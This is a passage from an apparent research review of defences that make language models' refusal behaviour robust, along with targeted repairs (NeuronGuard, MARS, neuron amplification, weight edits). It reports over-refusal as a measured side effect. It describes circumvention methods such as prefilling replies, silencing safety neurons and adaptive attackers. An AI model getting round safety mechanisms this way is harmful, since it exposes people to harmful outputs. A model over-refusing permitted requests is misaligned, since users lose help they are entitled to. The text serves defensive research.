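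With fail-closed training, six jailbreaks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average across five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, down from about 28%. The best competing defence, which perturbs a model's activations during training, allowed 2.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fail-closed training preserved more helpfulness than that defence, but Llama-2-7B still went from answering 72% of harmless prompts that look dangerous to 46%, and Gemma-2-9B from 100% to 76%. Average accuracy on general tests fell by only half a point. Each training step takes about twice as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. On a newer model, Granite-4.1-8B, jailbreak success fell from 46.0% to 1.9% with no loss of accuracy.

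Anyone who runs a model can also write the first words of its reply, an attack that leaves the model's refusal directions in place. The defence cut the average success rate of such attacks from 49.6% to 21.7%, but Llama-3-8B, the model with the best jailbreak results, still complied with at least 83.5% of harmful requests.

### NeuronGuard

In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to neurons, which they define as entries in a layer's activation vector. Their defence runs while a developer fine-tunes a model for an ordinary task. Every 200 steps, the developer trains a simple classifier at each layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts, and labels the 5% of neurons it relies on most to detect harm as the current safety neurons. The developer then trains the model to refuse harmful prompts both with those neurons intact and with them set to zero. An extra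 term in the training objective keeps the two sets of outputs similar. As other neurons start to carry the signal, later classifiers find them, and the training sets those to zero too.

The researchers tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters against five jailbreaks and one attack that silences safety neurons. In models fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, the neuron attack's success rate fell from 81–89% to 2–4%. The jailbreaks succeeded on at most 1% of prompts. Accuracy on four ordinary tasks fell by 1 to 7 points, with the largest drop on grade-school mathematics in Qwen2.5-7B.

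Tests that left out parts of the defence suggest that redistribution alone doesn't fully explain why it works. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal training without any silencing cut jailbreak success to between 7% and 11%, but the neuron attack still worked 71% of the time. When the researchers added silencing without the term that keeps the outputs similar, the attack worked 78% of the time. The full method reduced this to 4%, but success rose to 29% when they chose the neurons once instead of updating the list.

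Gao and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee, but it doesn't capture the benefit of redundancy. They assume that an attacker can exploit each of s safety neurons with probability α, and that exploiting any one of them is enough:

P = 1 − (1 − α)^s

With α = 0.02, 100 exposed neurons give a probability of 87%, and 20 give 33%. In this formula, exposing fewer neurons makes the model safer. If refusal were redundant, though, an attacker would have to disable many neurons, and having more of them would make the model safer. The guarantee also only sets an upper limit on attack success, and lowering that limit doesn't ensure that the actual rate falls. The experiments are better evidence for the defence than the proof is.

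### Attackers who know the defence, and other kinds of input

A defence can look strong because nobody has tried to get around it. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers of tamper-resistance often report that their methods withstand thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, but the best result other researchers have confirmed is several hundred steps.

Of the three groups, Gao and colleagues tested this most directly. They simulated one attacker who repeatedly finds and removes new safety neurons, and another who looks for neurons that the defence's linear classifiers would miss. These attacks succeeded 9% and 5% of the time, compared with 83% and 75% on the undefended model. Repeated searching should defeat redundancy, so the first result is encouraging, although the attacker stopped after five rounds.

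Coalson and Hong optimized three of their jailbreaks against each defended model and removed the directions that their own training had found. They did not simulate an attacker who keeps searching the finished model for new directions. The "Adaptive" jailbreak that Huang and colleagues used adapts a prompt to a model's responses and doesn't exploit knowledge of how the defence works.

None of the three groups tried to undo its defence by fine-tuning in its main experiments. ART's results give reason to doubt that a model that resists direction removal would also resist fine-tuning. But ART trains against the loss of one direction at a time, so its results don't show what would happen to a model with many independent routes to refusal. Researchers could answer this by fine-tuning the fail-closed models and their originals in the same way and comparing how much ability each loses before it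 stops refusing.

Only Gao and colleagues tested image input, and none of the three groups reports a test on audio. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the neuron attack succeeded on 99% of harmful requests converted into images and on 96% of sexually explicit pictures. With NeuronGuard, those figures fell to 2% and 1%, while accuracy on the ordinary task fell from 93% to 89%. However, the safety examples used in training were also in image form, so the experiment shows that the method can work on a vision model when developers have suitable image data. It doesn't establish that spreading refusal in a text model would protect it after someone attaches an image encoder. If an image fails to trigger refusal, extra routes that depend on the same trigger won't help.

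## What localization implies for targeted repair

If refusal depends on a few identifiable parts, a developer could make a model safer by strengthening only those parts. Such a repair should need little training and do little damage. If the parts found with text also handle images and speech, the developer wouldn't have to collect harmful pictures or recordings. Researchers have tried this with activations, neurons, weights and attention heads, and generally report safer models. It is harder to tell whether the repairs worked because they targeted the right parts, and earlier research on editing facts shows why.

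### Finding a behavior and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the best place to change a fact is the place where a model stores it. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.1%. The researchers then restore the original values in a few neighboring layers and measure how much of the probability comes back. If the probability returns to 46%, those layers get a score of about 0.5 out of 1.

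They then edited one layer at a time to make the model give a chosen false answer. A high tracing score did not predict a successful edit. At the layer where the editing method normally works, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing score raised this only to 94.8%.

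This is partly a ceiling effect. At every tested layer except the last, the edits achieved more than 96% of the maximum possible change on average, so there were few failures to predict. But these results also mean that an edit can override a fact from almost anywhere in the network. This makes sense because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit doesn't have to replace the old signal at its source if it can add one large enough to outweigh it.

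In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether a successful edit shows that a behavior is located where the edit was made. They tried to make Alpaca-7B answer more truthfully by steering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because a classifier could read truthfulness from their activations. With a standard steering vector, these heads worked much better than random ones. But when they trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, the random heads worked about as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning without restricting the edit to particular heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own, though a classifier could not read truthfulness particularly well from any of them.

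A successful repair confirms a localization only if the same kind of repair, designed equally well, fails on randomly chosen parts of the model. Without this control, a repair may still be useful, but it is weak evidence of where refusal is located.

### Steering only the inputs that look harmful

D'Incà and colleagues turned their finding that text refusal directions also work on images into a repair called MARS, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. At one layer, it subtracts the average activation for plain colored images, μ, and checks whether the result points toward refusal:

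h' = h + ρr if (h − μ)·r > 0; otherwise h' = h

Here r is the text refusal direction. The size of the push, ρ, is the distance from the centered activation to the nearer of two averages, one for text the model refused and one for text it answered. Limiting the push this way is meant to keep the activations within the region covered by the text examples.

The next table compares MARS with the classifier that Wang, Ma and colleagues trained to flag risky requests and that D'Incà and colleagues retested. The videos are harmful, but the text that comes with them is harmless. MMMU is a set of exam questions with images.

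| Model | Videos refused, unmodified | Videos refused, MARS | Videos refused, trained classifier | MMMU, unmodified | MMMU, MARS | MMMU, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2 | 28.8% | 69.2% | 88.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 48.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 76.9% | 51.3% | 51.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 28.8% | 88.2% | 40.3% | 50.8% | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 26.2% | 78.2% | 88.6% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 30.8% |

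The gain of 59.4 points in Qwen3-VL is impressive for a method that uses no harmful images or videos. The trained classifier refused more videos in the other three models but usually lowered exam accuracy more. It also refused 71% of safe images in Gemma 3, compared with 1.3% for MARS.

With MARS, Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of safe images in the captioning test, but its exam accuracy fell by about a quarter. Testing a repair on one kind of harmless input can therefore miss the damage it does on another.

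D'Incà and colleagues counted refusals by searching for key phrases, which seems to have exaggerated some gains. On a set of image jailbreaks, steering raised InternVL 3.5's refusal rate from 16.7% to 88.3%, but a safety classifier rated only 79.8% of the replies safe. So at least 8% of the replies contained a refusal phrase but were rated unsafe.

The choice of layer made a large difference. Steering every layer lowered refusal of unsafe images to below 1% in Gemma 3 and Molmo2, and also lowered their exam scores. The researchers chose the layer using text alone, partly by how well it separated harmful from harmless prompts. When they dropped that criterion, they selected a different layer in three models. Refusal of unsafe images then fell from 68% to 12% in Molmo2, and refusal of safe images rose from 10% to 33% in InternVL 3.5. Unlike in the experiments on facts, a measure of where information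 is readable helped the researchers choose where to intervene. But the study did not compare the refusal direction with a random direction of the same length, so the repair alone doesn't show that the effect depends on this particular direction.

### Strengthening shared neurons

Yu and colleagues strengthened the neurons they had found to matter for text, images and audio alike. Their first method, the amplifier, triples those neurons' activations while the model runs. The second fine-tunes only the weights that feed into them, fewer than 0.05% of the language model's parameters:

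W' = W + c(M ⊙ B)A

A and B are small trainable matrices and c is a constant. The mask M has ones in the rows of B that belong to the shared neurons and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying entry by entry (⊙) limits the change to those neurons. For training replies, the researchers used refusals they obtained by adding a safety instruction to each prompt.

The table shows attack success on harmful prompts that combine text and images. SARSteer is Lin and colleagues' steering method for speech. SPA-VL and ProEAT are forms of multimodal safety training. SPA-VL uses examples of better and worse replies, and ProEAT uses adversarial attacks.

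| Method | Qwen2.5-Omni | VITA-1.5 | MiniCPM-o-2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 46.0% | 59.4% |
| SARSteer | 22.2% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| SPA-VL | 15.0% | 44.2% | 52.0% |
| ProEAT | 22.0% | 3.6% | 52.8% |
| Amplifier | 12.2% | 17.0% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuned shared neurons | 11.2% | 3.6% | 7.0% |

The reported side effects of the amplifier and fine-tuning were small. Qwen2.5-Omni originally refused 41.3% of a set of harmless questions, compared with 42.0% with the amplifier and 41.0% after fine-tuning. SPA-VL raised the rate to 49.0% and SARSteer to 59.3%. VITA-1.5's rate rose by 3 points with the amplifier and hardly changed with fine-tuning. Neither the amplifier nor fine-tuning lowered accuracy on general tests of image and audio understanding. The harmless questions were all text, so the results don't establish whether the repaired models also refuse harmless pictures.

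Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned an equal number of random neurons. Average attack success in Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 29.1% to 21.0% with the random neurons and to 4.6% with the shared ones. In VITA-1.5, it fell from 27.7% to 17.9% and 1.6%. This comes close to the control needed in light of Wang and Veitch's results, because both sets of neurons were fine-tuned. Random neurons gave about a third of the reduction, so the choice of neurons mattered, although many random neurons are probably inactive on these prompts and therefore harder to train. Yu and colleagues report no such control for the amplifier.

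The fine-tuned version may have done better partly because its training prompts came from the same benchmark as the prompts in the table, although the researchers kept the two sets separate. On a different benchmark of harmful videos, attack success in Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 30.6% to 13.9% with the amplifier and to 16.6% with fine-tuning, though neither method had used any video. The amplifier also did better on a separate set of audio attacks, where attack success was 9.7%, compared with 15.4% for fine-tuning.

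### Changing the weights

Chu and colleagues permanently edited models based on their pathway from detection to refusal. They doubled the output weights of the detection and refusal heads and, in some models, increased those of the safety neurons by half. Under attacks with adversarial suffixes, the best edited version of each of six models gave safe replies to about 86% of harmful prompts on average, up from 42% before the edit. An attacker who adapts to the repair can undo a good part of this gain, since the average was only about 70% when the researchers optimized new suffixes against the edited models, compared with 43% for the originals.

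Chu and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 1.7 points on four standard tests, but the losses they list for individual models average about 2. Qwen2.5 lost almost 8 points on a test of physical common sense. The refusal rate for harmless prompts that look dangerous rose by 6 to 17 points in five models and fell by 5 in Llama-2. Chu and colleagues call these changes marginal, which is hard to accept for Mistral, whose rate rose from 31.6% to 48.3%.

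Strengthening the same heads further did not make the models safer. When the researchers quadrupled the heads' output, the six models gave safe replies to only 2% to 8% of the attacks. A smaller but still excessive increase had already cut Qwen3's exam accuracy from 73% to 43%, so quadrupling the output probably disrupted much more than refusal.

Chu and colleagues compared removing these components with removing random ones, but did not test strengthening random ones. Doubling random heads might also have made the models safer, since Kwon found that merely disturbing a model can restore refusal.

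Eswar and colleagues made models refuse more by setting chosen weight rows to zero, which worked far better than zeroing random rows from the same layers. This random control is fairer than one for steering, because once the rows are chosen, zeroing them leaves nothing else to optimize. The effect carried over to a separate benchmark, where the model refused 76% to 98% of prompts after the edits for hate and crime.

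But this repair also lowered the model's mathematics score and sharply raised over-refusal. The model's perplexity rose by only 2 to 4, so a developer who checked only fluency would have missed both problems.

A second method found largely different rows that also worked, so even a successful control doesn't show that the chosen rows are the only place to intervene. The rows seem to depend on the kind of harm. In Qwen3-8B, the sets for hate and crime shared 44.5% of their combined rows and those for medical and legal requests shared 28.7%, while sets from different pairs shared at most 13%. Eswar and colleagues predict that one edit could cover both hate and crime, but they haven't tested this.

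### Removing heads that suppress refusal

A repair can also remove components that suppress refusal. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, removing the 3% of attention heads that most suppressed refusal brought the attack success rate below 10% in poorly aligned reasoning models.

The researchers list reasons not to use this as a finished repair. The same heads may serve other purposes, self-repair may weaken the effect, and standard software for running models doesn't support such interventions. They also avoided removing 10% of the heads when generating answers, because the text might have become incoherent. Their main results don't include a comparison with random heads or measure whether the intervention increases over-refusal or reduces general ability.

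They then put the finding to a different use, which was to decide what to train on. For each harmful training prompt, they calculated how far the model's internal refusal score fell at the end of its reasoning:

misalignment score = score during the reasoning − score just before the answer

A prompt's misalignment score is the drop in the model's refusal score from its reasoning to the end, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives 0.7. Fine-tuning two models on the 700 prompts with the largest drops, out of about 40,000, reduced attack success on direct harmful requests from 32.0% to 5.0% in the larger model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the smaller one. Training on the full set reduced it to 2.5% and 1.0%, but lowered scores on a general exam by 2.0 and 2.5 points, compared with 1.0 and 0.7 points for the 700 prompts.

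This approach doesn't require knowing the best place to edit, because ordinary training determines which weights change. But the main comparison doesn't include training on 700 randomly chosen prompts. Even a random sample that small might have worked nearly as well, since these models already detect most of the harm.

### When refusal becomes too strong

Most tests of over-refusal use harmless questions that sound dangerous. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, studied over-refusal on ordinary questions about pictures. They told three vision models to answer only when the image clearly supported an answer. Qwen3-VL-8B, which had answered every question without this instruction, declined 28% to 56% of them with it, depending on the test.

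The researchers computed a direction from the difference between declined and answered questions, then added it to the activations or subtracted it from them. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B with the cautious instruction. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture.

| Test | Refusal direction | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2 | Unchanged | 63% | 32% | 5% |
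| VQA-v2 | Added | 51% | 45% | 4% |
| VQA-v2 | Subtracted | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| GQA | Unchanged | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| GQA | Added | 45% | 39% | 16% |
| GQA | Subtracted | 63% | 5% | 32% |
| POPE | Unchanged | 41% | 56% | 3% |
| POPE | Added | 34% | 65% | 1% |
| POPE | Subtracted | 68% | 1% | 33% |

Strengthening refusal reduced correct answers far more than wrong ones. On VQA-v2, the share of questions the model declined rose by 13 percentage points, while the share it answered correctly fell by 12 points and the share it answered wrongly fell by 1 point.

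Gupta and Chakraborty argue that the models could still get the answers from the picture when they refused to give them. They show that corrupting the picture changed the score of the reply's first word even when a model declined. This shows that the picture influenced the refusal, but not that the model could have answered correctly. The POPE results suggest that it often couldn't. Subtracting the direction increased correct answers by 27 points and wrong ones by 30, which is no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions. The published percentages for this result add up to 102%, so they are approximate. On VQA-v2, by contrast, most of the answers gained this way were correct.

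These refusals express uncertainty rather than concern about harm, so the numbers don't apply directly to safety repairs. But the directions for different kinds of refusal overlap, as the comparison of eleven categories showed, so an intervention meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests could also make it decline a question about a chart. This is one possible explanation for Qwen3.5's lower exam score under MARS. A developer should test a repair on ordinary image questions as well as suspicious-looking ones.

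### Compared with ordinary safety training

A developer who can already train a model has less reason to care where refusal is located. In tests by Yu and colleagues, fine-tuning all of Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone lowered average attack success from 29.1% to 7.3%, close to the 4.6% they got with the shared neurons. The gap was larger on a second benchmark of image prompts, where attack success was 18.9% with full fine-tuning and 12.5% with the shared neurons. Yu and colleagues tuned the settings of their own method on these models, and a different training setup could narrow the gap.

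Safety training with images can also help with speech. SPA-VL lowered attack success on prompts with audio from 23.2% to 5.0% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 60.2% to 28.4% in MiniCPM-o-2.6. It had almost no effect in VITA-1.5, but it did little for images there either. A repair that carries over to another kind of input is evidence that the model shares something between the two, but the repair can be made without first finding the shared neurons.

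Chu and colleagues' edit also compared well with text defences that require training. In Llama-3-8B, it raised the rate of safe replies under suffix attacks from 84% to 99%, while adversarial training raised it to 100% and Circuit Breakers, another trained defence, lowered it to 65%. The researchers ran these comparisons themselves, on 100 prompts. Targeted repair is practical because it can approach the results of training with less data and computation, or with no training. It is less clear that it produces a safer model than well-designed training would.

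### Where repairs taken from text should fail

A text-derived repair can work on an image only if the image activates what the repair strengthens. If a neuron has an activation of 4 on a harmful sentence and 0.1 on a harmful picture, tripling gives 12 and 0.3, so the neuron still barely responds to the picture. MARS would fail differently, because it applies a full push even when the projection on the text direction is weak, but no push when a picture's harmfulness doesn't appear along that direction.

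Li and colleagues' results suggest that such repairs would only partly help with pictures. Removing their text neurons eliminated roughly 30% of the refusals of harmful pictures, and the rest depended on something else. Yu and colleagues' image results don't show how serious this limitation is, because their prompts also contained text. In D'Incà and colleagues' captioning test, which is more informative, the models refused 43% to 79% of the unsafe images under MARS, so the text direction does capture a good deal of visual harm.

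Strengthening the few visual neurons that Li and colleagues found would be a poor substitute. These neurons seem to respond to surface features of the images used to find them, so the repair could work very well on similar images and fail on others. It might even reduce refusals of harmful pictures from other sources, since removing the neurons increased those refusals in six of the eight models that had them.

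Video provides the best example so far of a text-derived repair missing harm that the model represents. MARS raised InternVL 3.5's refusal rate to 70% on unsafe images but only to 12% on harmful videos. The trained classifier, which also reads the model's activations, refused 77% of the same videos. The comparison included no harmless videos, so some of those refusals may be indiscriminate. But the classifier refused only 5% of safe images in this model, so the activations probably contain a signal of harm that the text direction doesn't pick up.

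Harm that arises from combining a picture with a question should be hard to address for the same reason. Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B often recognized a dangerous object but did not treat it as a risk. Strengthening the later stages of refusal can't help if nothing activates them. Speech may have a similar gap when the danger lies in the speaker's tone or in background sounds, which the experiments on transfer between text and speech did not cover.
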